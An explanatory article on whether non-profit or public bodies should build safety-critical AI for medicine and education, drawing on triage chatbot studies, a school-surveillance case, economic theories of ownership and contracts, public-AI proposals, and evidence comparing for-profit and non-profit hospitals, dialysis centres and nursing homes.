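# Should safety-critical AI for medicine and education be built by non-profit or public bodies, and how would independent safety checking work?

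## Which AI in medicine and education is safety-critical, and who builds it today?

Hospitals, schools and universities use artificial intelligence (AI) for work ranging from reading X-rays to drafting lesson plans, and patients and pupils also use it on their own. Much of this software does little damage when it goes wrong, but some can injure a patient or harm a child's learning or mental health. An AI system is *safety-critical* when its failure, such as a missed diagnosis or a chatbot reply that worsens a pupil's distress, can cause serious harm to a person.

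Companies make most of these systems, which has prompted two proposals that people often treat as one. The first is that non-profit or public bodies should build the safety-critical services. The second is that someone independent of the builder should check a service before anyone relies on it. Either could be adopted without the other. A health ministry could build a symptom checker that no outsider examines, or a regulator could rigorously examine one built by a company.

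### Sorting the products by what a failure does

How much a product's errors matter depends on how bad the result can be and whether somebody can notice the error before it causes harm.

| Product | What it does | What a failure can do | Who might catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-reading device | Marks suspected disease on a scan, or moves urgent scans up the queue | Leave a cancer or a stroke untreated | The radiologist |
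| Early-warning alert | Tracks ward patients' readings and warns of decline | Stay silent over a dying patient, or ring so often that nurses stop responding | Ward staff |
| Clinician's assistant | Suggests diagnoses, tests or doses to a doctor | Steer the doctor to the wrong treatment | The doctor |
| Consumer health chatbot | Tells people what their symptoms may mean and how soon to seek care | Keep someone at home during an emergency | Often nobody |
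| Note-taking tool | Records a consultation and writes the summary | Put a wrong drug, or omit an allergy, in the record | The doctor who signs the note |
| Tutor | Explains, sets practice, answers pupils' questions | Teach errors, do the pupil's thinking, or mishandle a confession of distress | A teacher, perhaps weeks later |
| Marking or admissions tool | Grades work or ranks applicants | Cost someone a qualification or a place | An appeal, if the applicant knows to make one |
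| Distress detection | Scans pupils' messages and files for signs of self-harm or violence | Miss a child at risk, or bring the police to a harmless one | Staff who review the alerts |
| Lesson planner | Drafts lessons and quizzes | Put a mistake into a lesson | The teacher, before class |

Lesson planners sit at the bottom of any such ranking and consumer health chatbots near the top, largely because of the last column. The middle is harder to rank because products change. The British government's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare's *Call for Evidence* (2025) describes note-taking tools that save doctors typing, and a newer kind of service that acts as an adviser too, giving patients a record of the conversation along with advice based on it. For this reason testers work from a product's *intended use*, the developer's statement of what the product is for, who uses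 it and on whom. People may still use the product in other ways, as when a pupil tells an AI maths tutor that she wants to die.

### One failure in medicine, one in education

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer feature of its chatbot ChatGPT. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested its triage, meaning whether it sent people to the right place at the right speed, in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). Physicians wrote 60 short case descriptions and agreed on the correct urgency for each. The team then ran every case in 16 variants, changing details such as the patient's race and sex or whether a relative said the problem was probably nothing.

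Four of the cases were unambiguous emergencies: a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), each with and without test results. In 33 of its 64 answers to those cases, the chatbot told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33. In one case, a 36-year-old man had used his rescue inhaler four times without relief, and the chatbot did not send him to the emergency department in 15 of 16 variants. It made no such error in 128 answers on textbook emergencies such as stroke and anaphylaxis.

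Later work has weakened the headline rate of 52%. The test forced the chatbot to answer with a single letter and forbade it to ask questions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on a new asthma case, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the emergency department in none of 25 tries when it had to pick a letter, and in all 25 when it could write freely. On the original four emergencies, however, six models undertriaged 50% of the time in free text, compared with 17% with the original prompt. Every free-text miss was advice to be seen the same day, which had no separate category on the scoring scale. These results don't support the general claim that health chatbots undertriage half of emergencies.

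Ramaswamy and colleagues also found a narrower problem when they tested ChatGPT Health with the case of a 27-year-old man who had thought about taking a lot of pills. A crisis-line banner appeared in all 16 variants when the message gave only his symptoms, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal laboratory results. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not retest this because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT Health in their region. No nurse can catch such an error before it reaches the patient. The evidence on triage tools within ordinary primary care is less worrying. The review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* reports undertriage between 2% and 17%, and no serious adverse event that any study attributed to the software.

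One failure in education began in August 2023, when a 13-year-old girl at Fairview Middle School in Tennessee made an offensive joke in an online chat with classmates who had teased her about her tanned skin. The school used software from the company Gaggle that scans pupils' school accounts, and it flagged the joke. According to the Associated Press' *Schools are using AI surveillance to protect students*, she was arrested before the morning was over, and her mother says she was then interrogated, strip-searched and kept overnight in a jail cell. Fortune (2025) reports that a Tennessee law passed in 2023 requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately.

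This failure is unusual because the software did roughly what its buyers wanted, which was to find alarming words. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, blamed how the case was handled and said the system is meant to let adults step in early, not to involve the police, according to the news agency UNB. Educators quoted in the same coverage credit such monitoring with saving lives. There is no count of either the lives saved or the arrests, so the two can't be compared.

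### Three layers, three possible owners

The girl's mother could blame Gaggle for making the detector, the school for choosing to run it, or the state for writing the rule about the police. Most AI services similarly divide into three layers.

The bottom layer is the *base model*, a general-purpose system such as OpenAI's GPT series or Google's Gemini, which can write, reason and answer questions on nearly anything. Training one takes a great deal of money and computing power. The middle layer is the *application*, the product that a patient, clinician, teacher or pupil opens. Its maker writes the base model's standing instructions, connects the model to records or a curriculum, and adds safeguards like the crisis banner. The top layer is the hospital or school that deploys the application and decides who may use it and who reads its alerts.

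Harm can start at any of these layers. A base model may misjudge asthma, an application may suppress a banner, and at the top layer harm comes from settings and staffing. In Lawrence, Kansas, Gaggle's software deleted pupils' photographs from their school storage after a false alarm, and it flagged one student for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". The district kept the software, and the radio station WPLN reports that officials later changed its settings to reduce false alerts.

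"Who builds it?" is therefore several questions, and the answers for a single service often differ:

- With ChatGPT, OpenAI owns the base model and the application, and there is usually no top layer at all, only a person with a phone.
- With Khanmigo, a tutor and teaching assistant, the application belongs to Khan Academy, an American non-profit. The features it launched for the 2026 school year use Google's Gemini models, as Khan Academy's *New AI Tools Bring Interactive Diagrams and Targeted Practice* (2026) sets out, and American school districts, which are public bodies, put the tutor in front of pupils. England's lesson planner Aila has a similar mixture, with a publicly owned application on top of a company's base model.
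- Many image-reading devices have no general-purpose model underneath. A manufacturer trains the software for one task and sells it to a hospital, which may itself be public, non-profit or commercial.

A demand for "public AI in schools" could mean a publicly owned Gemini, a publicly owned Khanmigo, or what most pupils already have, a public school that uses someone else's product. The costs of these options differ widely.

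### Companies, non-profits and public bodies

The labels for owners turn on two points: who controls the organisation, and who may take the surplus, meaning whatever income remains after costs.

A *company* has shareholders or other owners, who control it, usually through an elected board, and may take its surplus as profit. A *non-profit* has a board but no owners. It may charge fees and earn a surplus, as many do, but it must keep the money for its purposes. Khan Academy, for example, sells its district programme to schools and also takes donations. A *public body*, such as a health service, a ministry or a state-funded agency, is owned or controlled by government, and any surplus remains public money.

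None of these forms guarantees how an organisation will behave, and one organisation can combine them. OpenAI, for example, started as a non-profit in 2015 and now sells its products through a company with outside investors.

*Public AI* is a narrower idea than non-profit AI. In *An Alternative to Regulation*, Vincent, Bau and colleagues (2023) define it as AI that is publicly accessible, publicly funded or provided, and governed by public bodies answerable to the public. Their examples include a "public option" that competes with commercial chatbots, a national AI agency modelled on a national health service, and library-like organisations that give people access to a range of models. Khanmigo would not qualify, since no public body governs it. Vincent and colleagues allow a public service to run on a privately developed or open-source model, so a service can count as public AI even if a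 company owns the underlying model.

### Building, commissioning, buying and checking

A government that wants safer AI in its clinics and classrooms has four quite different jobs open to it.

A government can *build* an application, using its own staff to write and run it. It can *commission* one, paying a company, university or charity to make it to the government's specification. Vincent and colleagues consider commissioning a particular strength of governments, and point to the COVID-19 vaccines and the human genome project. A government can also *buy* a finished product, which leaves the design to the seller. And it can *check* products, whoever made them.

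The difference between commissioning a tool and buying one matters for safety, though it is easy to blur in practice. A commissioner can write requirements into the design, for instance that the tool must always ask an asthma patient whether the inhaler has worked, while a buyer can only choose among the products on sale. Germany's medical on-call line 116117, NHS 111 in the United Kingdom, 1177 in Sweden and Healthdirect in Australia all rely on triage software. The German study *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data* notes that competing products which all conform to medical device rules still appear to give different and sometimes conflicting results, and that national agencies therefore need their own evidence to choose between them.

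Checking is the hardest job to combine with the others. In Great Britain, makers of low-risk medical devices vouch for their own products, while outside organisations called Approved Bodies assess medium- and high-risk ones before the maker registers them with the state regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). Some health AI falls outside the definition of a medical device. The MHRA set up the National Commission to advise on new rules, and the government has accepted its recommendations (MHRA, *What the National Commission's recommendations mean for you*, 2026). The government also wants the NHS to become the most AI-enabled health system in the world, and it pays for much of what the NHS buys. An *independent check* is an assessment by a body that did not build the product and does not gain if it passes. A regulator easily meets the first condition, but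 the second takes more care when its own government is eager to buy such products.

### The suppliers in late 2026

The best public record of medical devices that contain AI is the list kept by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises devices for sale in the United States. *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and Youn, 2026) analysed all 1,430 authorisations up to the end of 2025, 331 of them from that year. By the update of 4 September 2026, the list had grown to 1,614 entries, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). Roughly three in four are for radiology.

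Of the 576 manufacturers Lee and Youn counted, the 474 start-ups hold 65% of the authorisations and 70 large, long-established firms hold 27%. Five technology companies together hold 13, less than 1%. The biggest individual suppliers are scanner makers. At the end of March 2026, GE HealthCare had 130 authorisations, Siemens Healthineers 95 and Philips 58, according to RT Medical's *FDA reveals the top 10 radiology AI vendors*.

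All four of Lee and Youn's categories are kinds of company, so the study doesn't show how many public or non-profit manufacturers, if any, are on the list. The list also doesn't show how many different devices are in use, because an updated version of a device can count as a new entry and a hospital may never switch on a device that the FDA has authorised.

Consumer health chatbots reach far more people directly, and come from far fewer suppliers. OpenAI says that more than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT. In July 2026 it began letting adult users in the United States connect their medical records and Apple Health data (OpenAI, *Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). OpenAI also reports that its newer models are better at recognising when someone needs urgent care, but this result comes from its own evaluations, which it developed with hundreds of physicians. In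 Britain, a survey cited by the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare found that just under one person in ten uses a chatbot as their main source of health information.

Education has no equivalent of the FDA's list, so information about who builds its AI comes from the suppliers. Companies such as Gaggle sell the monitoring software, and companies also sell many of the tutors, such as Amira, which a New Mexico summer reading programme used in 2025, according to LA School Report's *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says* (2026). Khan Academy, a non-profit, is the large exception. Its annual report says 2.0 million pupils, teachers and parents used Khanmigo in the 2024–25 school year, including 770,000 pupils who had it through American school districts, and it now advertises more than 600 partner districts. Google supplies Khan Academy and has also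 become part of the operation. Its charitable arm, Google.org, supported the new Khanmigo features with a fellowship. *Partnering with Khan Academy on building AI tools for classrooms* (Carter, 2026), published on Google's own blog, presents the results, which are interactive visual aids for pupils and practice material that teachers control.

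## Why might a non-profit or public builder make safer AI, and why might it not?

People who want a public body or a charity to build medical or classroom AI usually argue that whoever keeps the profit will skimp on things buyers can't see. Economists and lawyers developed this argument for hospitals, charities and prisons decades before anyone applied it to software, and their versions disagree about when ownership matters.

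### Care that the patient cannot judge

Arrow (1963), in *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care*, asked why medicine differs so much from other trades. Doctors hardly advertised or competed openly on price, and in 1958 for-profit hospitals held only about 3% of American hospital beds, non-profits 30% and governments the rest.

Arrow argued that a patient can't test a treatment before having it and isn't seriously ill often enough to learn much from experience. The doctor knows far more about what the treatment will do, and both of them know that. Buying more information doesn't solve the problem, because a patient can't judge what advice is worth without already having it. The patient therefore has to trust the doctor, and the doctor has to look trustworthy, which means not visibly chasing income. Arrow thought this also explained why few hospitals were run for profit, since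 the word "profit", he wrote, "is a signal that denies the trust relations".

Arrow's problem is worst in products that people use alone, such as consumer health chatbots. Someone with severe asthma who follows a chatbot's advice to wait a day or two, and happens to recover, never learns that the advice was dangerous. A hospital that buys an image-reading device knows much more, because it handles thousands of scans and can compare the device's marks with later diagnoses.

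Arrow's argument supports non-profit builders less than it may seem to. He was explaining why patients and donors might prefer non-profit hospitals, and did not show that these hospitals gave better care. He also offered another explanation, that subsidies make them cheaper, and he was wary of drawing any policy conclusions. The trust he described is trust in a doctor who has long training, a licence and a recognised duty to the patient. A chatbot has none of these, even if it carries a charity's name.

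Arrow also wrote that the state can license an occupation and exclude everyone else, certify good practitioners without excluding the others, or leave buyers to choose for themselves. The best option depends on how hard the choice is and how serious a mistake would be. In a footnote, he cited the economist R. Kessel's warning that a medical licence guarantees training but not continued good performance as medicine changes. Similarly, checking an AI system once doesn't guarantee that it will perform well after its maker updates it.

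### A seller who may not keep the profit

In 1980 the American legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued that non-profits exist because of *contract failure*, which happens when buyers can't hold a seller to the bargain because they can't observe what they are getting. Because a non-profit has to keep its surplus, the people who run it gain less by cheating. *Assessing the "Contract Failure" Explanation for Nonprofit Organizations and Their Tax-Exempt Status* gives two standard cases, nursing care and famine relief in a foreign country, where the donor never sees whether the food arrives. Buyers of tutoring software have the same problem. Parents see the homework marks but seldom the conversations, and a school can't easily tell whether the tutor taught a pupil or did the work for her.

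*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026), an article in the *American Business Law Journal*, challenges the core of this reasoning. Hansmann's theory holds that a non-profit manager gains less from cheating than a company's manager does. The article argues that neither manager makes that comparison. Each considers whether cheating would leave him better off than honest work, and poor quality saves effort as well as money. A non-profit manager who can't keep the savings can still benefit by working less. Non-profits do give away some of their resources, and buyers could trust those transactions if they could identify them, but usually they can't. The non-profit label doesn't distinguish honest sellers from dishonest ones either, because adopting it costs a bad provider no more than a good one, and possibly less.

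This is a good reason not to rely on the label alone, but it is less convincing for organisations whose staff care about the work, because it depends on managers wanting only income and leisure. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (2025) presents a rival theory, in which an organisation's purpose helps to explain why non-profits succeed. It adds that Hansmann's examples are dated. Students can now learn a good deal about universities from rankings, while dental practices, whose patients still know little, mostly run for profit. Patients may accept this partly because dentists need a licence.

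Non-profits also have a harder time raising money. They have no shares to sell, and Hansmann argued that they also struggle to borrow enough, so they tend to invest too little in the fields that suit them. In AI this matters most for the base model, which costs more to train than almost any charity can raise. OpenAI, which began as a non-profit and became a business with outside investors, fits this pattern.

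### Quality that a contract cannot specify

The buyers in Hansmann's argument are donors and families. A health service or school system is a stronger buyer because it has lawyers who can write a detailed contract. In *The Proper Scope of Government*, Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) argue that if a contract could cover everything, a government would get the same result from its own staff as from a company. Ownership matters because even detailed contracts have gaps, and the owner decides whatever the contract leaves open.

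Their main case was prisons, where contracts leave a lot unspecified. The American Correctional Association had 463 standards for adult institutions, but they typically required a written policy without specifying its contents. At a detention centre in Elizabeth, New Jersey, the government's contract named the types of worker that the operator, ESMOR, should hire, but its terms were loose enough to let ESMOR hire people who had previously guarded goods in warehouses. When detainees rioted in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. A contract for medical AI could likewise require "clinical oversight" without specifying how many clinicians must read how many conversations.

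#### A worked example

Suppose a health service wants a triage AI for its telephone line. It can hire a company or put one of its own managers in charge. The contract fixes a price, the hours of service and a score the software must reach on a set of test cases.

Nurses read a sample of each week's conversations, looking for bad advice. Dropping them would save 100, and the software would still pass its test, but mistakes that the nurses used to catch would reach patients and do harm worth 150. The contract doesn't mention the nurses and the company owns the system, so it can drop them without anyone's permission. It does, because it keeps the whole 100 and bears none of the 150. A public manager would have to ask the health service, which counts harm to patients as its own loss. The health service would refuse, because the change would leave it 50 worse off.

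Now suppose somebody sees how to make the software ask breathless patients better questions. The work would cost 40 and be worth 100 to patients. The company can't bill for work outside the contract, so it negotiates, and the two sides split the value evenly. The company receives 50 and goes ahead. The public manager has less bargaining power, because once colleagues know his idea, the health service could give the job to somebody else and still get, say, half of its value. He therefore bargains over the remaining 50 and gets 25. That is less than the work would cost, so the improvement never happens.

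Under the company, the cut loses 50 overall and the improvement gains 60, for a total of +10. Under the public manager, nothing changes, so the total is 0. The company does slightly better here, but slightly different numbers could reverse the result.

| Assumption | Total gain, company | Total gain, public manager |
|---|---|---|
| The example as given | +10 | 0 |
| The cut does harm worth 200 instead of 150 | −40 | 0 |
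| The public manager is irreplaceable, so gets 50 for the improvement | +10 | +60 |
| The contract forbids the cut, and a check can detect it | +60 | 0 |

The last row matters for the other proposal, independent checking, because a checker able to notice that the nurses had gone would raise the company's total to 60, as much as the best public manager achieves. The totals also don't show who gains and who loses. In this example, the company is 110 better off, and patients and the health service together are 100 worse off, unless the health service bargained for a low enough price at the start. Anyone who thinks that a company's savings can't make up for a patient's injury will prefer the public manager even in the first row.

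Hart and colleagues did not analyse a cost cut whose damage exceeds its savings, though they say the analysis would be easy. Their model also assumes that both sides can see the damage, even if neither could prove it in court. A health service that saw the nurses leave would offer the company between 100 and 150 to bring them back, and the company would accept. The harm in the example therefore depends on the health service not noticing. That is realistic with software, since a supplier can switch to a cheaper underlying model without changing what appears on the screen.

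The public half of the example holds only if the health service puts patients first. A health service ordered to save 100 by the end of the financial year has the same motive as the company, and it can give itself permission. Triage adds another financial incentive, because a health service that pays for emergency visits saves money whenever the software sends fewer people to hospital.

#### The general rule

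In the full model, a manager chooses how much effort to put into cutting costs and how much into improving quality. Each unit of effort costs him 1, and he stops when another unit would bring him less than that. The last unit of cost-cutting effort saves c′ and does b′ of damage to quality, while the last unit of effort on improvement is worth β′. The share of an idea's value that the government can't obtain without the public manager is λ (lambda), which is between 0 and 1 and was one half in the example.

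| | Cost-cutting stops when | Improvement stops when |
|---|---|---|
| Best for everyone | c′ − b′ = 1 | β′ = 1 |
| Company | c′ = 1 | ½ β′ = 1 |
| Public manager | (λ/2)(c′ − b′) = 1 | (λ/2) β′ = 1 |

The company ignores the damage, b′, when it decides how much to cut costs, so it cuts too far. It also improves too little, because it collects only half of what an improvement is worth. The public manager takes the damage into account, but he keeps so little of any gain that he does too little cost-cutting and too little improvement. He puts as much effort into improvement as the company only when λ is 1, meaning that nobody could replace him. The company therefore always has lower costs, but its quality can be higher or lower.

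Public provision does better when a contract can't prevent cost cuts that would do heavy damage, and when either improvements matter little or public staff have nearly as much reason to make them as a company would. Corruption strengthens the case for public provision, because a politician can extract a bigger bribe for a lucrative contract than for a prison warden's job that the next official could take away. But politicians can also use public payrolls to reward their supporters, which weakens the case. Companies do better where a contract or competition can protect quality and where innovation is important.

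By these tests, an image-reading device resembles a weapon, which Hart and colleagues would leave to private suppliers. In both cases innovation is valuable, and the buyer can set performance requirements and test against them. The buyer can test an image-reading device on scans whose diagnoses it already knows. The theory doesn't settle who should build triage AI, because hidden cuts could do great damage and improvements could do great good. Hart and colleagues met the same difficulty with health care as a whole. They saw a stronger case for some government ownership there than in schooling, because patients often can't tell when a hospital has skimped and so don't leave.

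They thought the case for private schools was extremely strong, provided that the state pays and parents choose. That conclusion doesn't carry over to AI tutors, because the district usually picks the tutor and a family that dislikes it would have to change schools to avoid it.

Their discussion of foreign policy gives another argument for public ownership that applies to AI. A government that keeps changing its mind must renegotiate with a contractor each time, and the contractor can charge heavily, whereas an employee does the new job. Medical guidance also changes often. If a new virus appears, a health service that doesn't control its triage software has to pay whatever the supplier can charge for each revision.

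The model may also make companies look better than they are, because in it the owner runs the firm. An engineer at a large company shares the reward for a good idea with shareholders as well as the customer, and could have no more reason to improve the product than a public employee.

### The case for a public option

Economists who compare different kinds of owner assume that somebody can specify at least the basic service. The political case for public AI starts from the worry that a few companies will decide what that service is. The security specialist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, made this case in 2023 in *On the Need for an AI Public Option*, published in Schneier on Security. They argue that AI assistants will take part in nearly everything their users do while working for the companies that own them. Only a handful of companies can afford to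 train the best models, but governments can too. Schneier and Sanders want the United States to fund and direct its own models, which anyone could build on.

Schneier and Sanders reject two cheaper alternatives, licensing a company's model and relying on non-profits. A government that licensed a model would not know in detail how the company trained it and could not control that training. Non-profits depend on private interests that can change without the public having any say, and their example is OpenAI.

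In *How public AI can strengthen democracy*, Sanders, Schneier and Eisen (2024) proposed a federal agency to build AI models, called the Centers for AI Services after the body that runs American public health insurance. They compare its scale to that of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which had 3,400 staff and a budget of $1.65 billion in 2023. The agency would decide what data its models learn from, how human feedback shapes them, and whose interests come first when it limits harm. Companies would still sell their own models. The public model would be a counterbalance, as Schneier on Security's *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI* puts it, and would set a standard of price, quality and ethics that companies had to match or beat.

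That standard is the most useful part of the plan for patients and pupils. If a free public chatbot reliably told people with severe asthma to go to hospital, a company whose chatbot didn't would face pressure to explain why. But that pressure only works if people can see the difference, and Arrow's patient can't, so somebody would have to test both chatbots and publish the results.

The plan also doesn't cover the products that do the harm. Sanders and colleagues would have the government offer the base model and perhaps a simple chatbot, and leave specialised products to private firms. A company could then build a triage service on a public model and still remove the nurses.

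Vincent and colleagues also argue that a government that builds AI gains practical experience it can't get by regulating from outside, and that its regulators can draw on this experience even if few people ever use the public model. On this view, public building supports checking but doesn't replace it.

#### Revenue from attention

Another argument for non-profit or public builders is that a business funded by advertising earns more the longer people stay, and one that sells subscriptions to individuals needs them to keep coming back. Good teaching and good medical advice often lead people to use a product less. A tutor succeeds when the pupil can manage without it, and a health chatbot should sometimes end the conversation and send the person to a doctor. A chatbot that distressed teenagers find pleasant company may keep them talking when they need help from an adult.

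Sanders and colleagues point to search engines and social media, where Google and Facebook became dominant by offering free services funded by advertising. They argue that this harmed privacy and the quality of public information. Similar harm is plausible with AI tutors and health chatbots, but this evidence doesn't measure it in either.

Ownership is a rough guide to who has a motive to increase use. A company that sells a tutor to a school district for a fixed fee gains nothing from an extra hour of chat, though it wants the district to renew. Non-profits and public bodies also like large user numbers, which help them win grants and defend budgets. A buyer who is worried about this motive can address it directly by refusing to pay according to use and asking for evidence of learning.

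### Can a government do it well?

In *The government has no business in AI* (Washington Examiner, June 2026), the economist Jeremy Nighohossian of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market think tank, argues against government-built AI. He was answering the commentator Ezra Klein, who had proposed a government-developed public option, and Senator Bernie Sanders, who wanted the government to own AI companies. Nighohossian thinks governments are good at collecting data and running programmes with clear rules, but bad at building commercial services. Healthcare.gov, the federal health insurance website, failed at its launch after years of preparation, and the tax authority recently needed billions of dollars to update its systems. He argues that a state builder would have to compete for scarce chips and engineers with the richest companies in history, that politicians would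 fight over where to put the data centres, and that a government AI would be obsolete before it was finished.

Sanders and colleagues had already replied that federal agencies run space observatories, particle colliders and nuclear weapons, which are among the most complicated things anyone has made. The Webb space telescope ran decades late and billions over budget, but private projects fail as well. However, a telescope serves a small number of experts, and its purpose hardly changes after launch. A triage service is much more like Healthcare.gov because it has millions of untrained users and needs constant correction.

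Nighohossian's objections about chips, data centres and star engineers apply to base models. A public body that builds only the application, as England did with its lesson planner, avoids most of them but depends on a company for the base model. It can also commission the work, so that a contractor employs the scarce engineers. But it then relies on a contract, with all the gaps that Hart and colleagues described.

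#### Slow improvement and patient budgets

Schneier and Sanders concede that a public model might be worse and improve more slowly, because of closer ethical scrutiny, political constraints and the lack of competition. They argue that wider access would be worth the loss, and that open-source software shows private companies aren't always the most innovative. That seems a fair trade for a general assistant, but a much less attractive one for triage, where a model that lags behind its rivals misses emergencies that they would catch. The scrutiny might catch some of those errors before release, but only testing can show whether it would catch enough of them.

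A company whose product fails loses customers and eventually closes, while a failing public project can ask the treasury for more money. Sanders and colleagues see this as a strength, because public investment can carry a project through false starts that would make a company in a hurry give up. Both descriptions are accurate, so someone has to decide when more funding would be wasteful. Vincent and colleagues expect users to decide, since a public service that can't compete risks becoming irrelevant. That works for a chatbot that people choose on their phones, but not for software that a hospital or school assigns to them.

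#### Politics

Any builder of a language model has to choose which sources and values the model should follow. Nighohossian expects the choice between the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* to depend on who holds power, and cites the influence President Donald Trump gained across government in the first year of his second term. The equivalent in medicine and education would be a health service's advice on vaccines or contraception, or a school's history lessons, changing after an election.

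Political instability is the most damaging objection to a public builder, because supporters of public AI largely accept that the risk is real. Sanders and colleagues write that recent political shifts have been alarming, and that essential technology can't be uprooted every four to eight years. Their remedy is to put public AI in the hands of democratic institutions that act in good faith, but they don't say how to ensure that institutions do so. A non-profit is more independent of ministers but has donors to please, a weakness that Schneier and Sanders point out. Companies can also change course abruptly, though their customers may be free to leave.

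#### One builder for everyone

If every caller to a national health line speaks to the same software, a gap in its knowledge of asthma affects callers across the country. Several suppliers would probably make different mistakes, and a patient who got odd advice from one could try another. Comparing their systems would also reveal faults that nobody would notice in a single system.

Private markets don't reliably supply that variety. Hundreds of millions of people already take health questions to one company's chatbot, and separate products can share a base model and its faults. Vincent and colleagues argue that a medical industry relying on one or two private models is exposed whenever their owners change policy. A public service has the advantage that, once someone finds a fault, one correction reaches everyone. The risk comes from having a single system, whoever owns it, and is greatest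 where users have no alternative. Schneier and Sanders's proposal for a public competitor avoids this risk, but a health ministry that required every clinic to use its own software would create it.

#### A government that marks its own work

A public builder and its regulator often answer to the same government, sometimes to the same minister. An official who reports a dangerous fault in the state's own triage service embarrasses his employer, so he may find it easier to call the fault minor. Companies have a similar conflict of interest when they test their own products, as OpenAI does with its health advice. But a regulator has no such reason to play down a company's faults, unless the government chose the company.

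That exception is wide, because governments buy so much of what hospitals and schools use. In Elizabeth the immigration service had its own officers on the site, but ESMOR told its guards not to share information with them. When one officer complained about the centre months before the riot, ESMOR encouraged the service to reassign him. The service's own report showed that it had not done what it could to enforce the contract. Both in-house builders and favoured contractors therefore need a checker that can see inside the system and doesn't report to the people who chose the builder.

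## Do non-profit and public hospitals, care homes and colleges do better than for-profit ones?

Companies, non-profits and governments have run hospitals, care homes and colleges side by side for decades, so researchers can test the theory that the profit motive leads providers to cut quality where buyers can't see it. Most of the evidence is American, and in health care it favours non-profits over for-profits, usually by a small margin and with exceptions. The evidence on public providers is thinner.

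The main difficulty in comparing hospitals is *selection bias*. Patients don't choose hospitals at random, and some hospitals are selective about whom they admit. If sicker people tend to go to public hospitals, those hospitals may have higher death rates even if their care is better. NBER's *VA Hospital Care Improves Health and Lowers Cost* finds that elderly American veterans who choose the government's veterans' hospitals are on average sicker than those who choose private ones.

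### Comparing similar patients

Most researchers deal with selection by comparing patients of similar age, sex and recorded illness. Devereaux, Schünemann and colleagues (2002), in *Comparison of Mortality Between Private For-Profit and Private Not-For-Profit Hemodialysis Centers*, pooled such studies of American dialysis centres, which clean the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. They found eight studies, covering more than 500,000 patient-years between 1973 and 1997, and blacked out the results before deciding which studies qualified. Their main estimate used four, chosen to limit double-counting of patients. They estimated that the risk of death was 8% higher in for-profit centres, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) of 4% to 13%. A fifth to a quarter of these patients died each year, so the team estimated that there were about 2,500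 extra deaths a year, with a plausible range of 1,200 to 4,000.

One of the four studies found a 29% lower risk in for-profit centres. It compared free-standing for-profit centres with non-profit centres inside hospitals, so it couldn't separate the effect of ownership from that of the setting. The other three had very similar results, with a 9% higher risk in for-profit centres.

The same team found a smaller gap in hospitals. Across 14 American studies, patients in for-profit hospitals had a 2% higher risk of death than those in non-profits (confidence interval 0.3% to 3.8%), according to *Does Ownership Matter?*, an overview of systematic reviews by Herrera, Rada and colleagues (2014). A single study of 1.6 million births found a 9.5% higher risk of death for babies in for-profit hospitals.

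Researchers can fairly adjust for patients' age, which hospitals don't choose, but not for staffing, because the owner decides how many nurses to hire. If for-profit hospitals have more deaths because they employ fewer nurses, comparing only hospitals with equal staffing hides that effect. In two of the hospital studies, adjusting for staffing reduced the extra risk of death from 6% to 4% and from 3% to 1%. Devereaux and colleagues call this over-adjustment, and they also found it in two of the eight dialysis studies.

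The opposite mistake is to adjust for too little. *Confounders of mortality and hospitalization rate calculations* compares 400,040 dialysis patients and starts with 5% fewer hospital admissions among those at non-profit centres. The gap was 4% after adjustment for age, race, sex and time on dialysis. It was zero after further adjustment for region, how long the centre had had its owner and whether the patient had seen a kidney specialist before starting dialysis. It is fair to adjust for earlier specialist care, since it comes before the centre meets the patient. But the last step left only 276,680 patients in the analysis, so part of the change may come from studying a different group.

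Newer dialysis research hasn't settled the matter. *Comparative mortality of hemodialysis patients at for-profit and not-for-profit dialysis facilities* reports similar death rates at both kinds of facility between 1998 and 2003. A later meta-analysis, *Mortality at For-Profit Versus Not-For-Profit Hemodialysis Centers* (2020), pooled nine studies covering 1.16 million patient-years and found 7% higher odds of death in for-profit centres (interval 4% to 11%). That is close to the 2002 figure, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but all the studies could share a bias.

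The Canadian kidney specialists Blake and Mendelssohn raised a different objection to the 2002 paper. They argued that a dialysis system should also be judged by how many people it treats, and that private capital makes treatment easier to get. These death rates leave out patients who never get a place at a centre.

### Nursing homes

Quality in nursing homes is especially hard for buyers to judge, because many residents are frail or have dementia. *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care* gives the results of a meta-analysis of 82 studies:

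| Measure | Non-profit compared with for-profit | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Number or quality of staff | 11% higher | 7% to 14% higher |
| Residents with pressure ulcers | 9% lower | 2% to 17% lower |
| Faults found by government inspectors | 10% lower | 22% lower to 4% higher |
| Use of physical restraints | 7% lower | 18% lower to 5% higher |

The last two differences could be due to chance. All the statistically significant measures favoured non-profits in 40 of the 82 studies, and for-profits in only three.

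Price may explain part of the quality gap. *Trade-off Between Quality, Price, and Profit Orientation in Germany's Nursing Homes* (Geraedts, Harrington and colleagues, 2015) used official inspections of all 10,168 German homes. For-profit homes had lower quality in five of six categories, but they charged about 10% less. Some families may have knowingly bought a cheaper service rather than been cheated.

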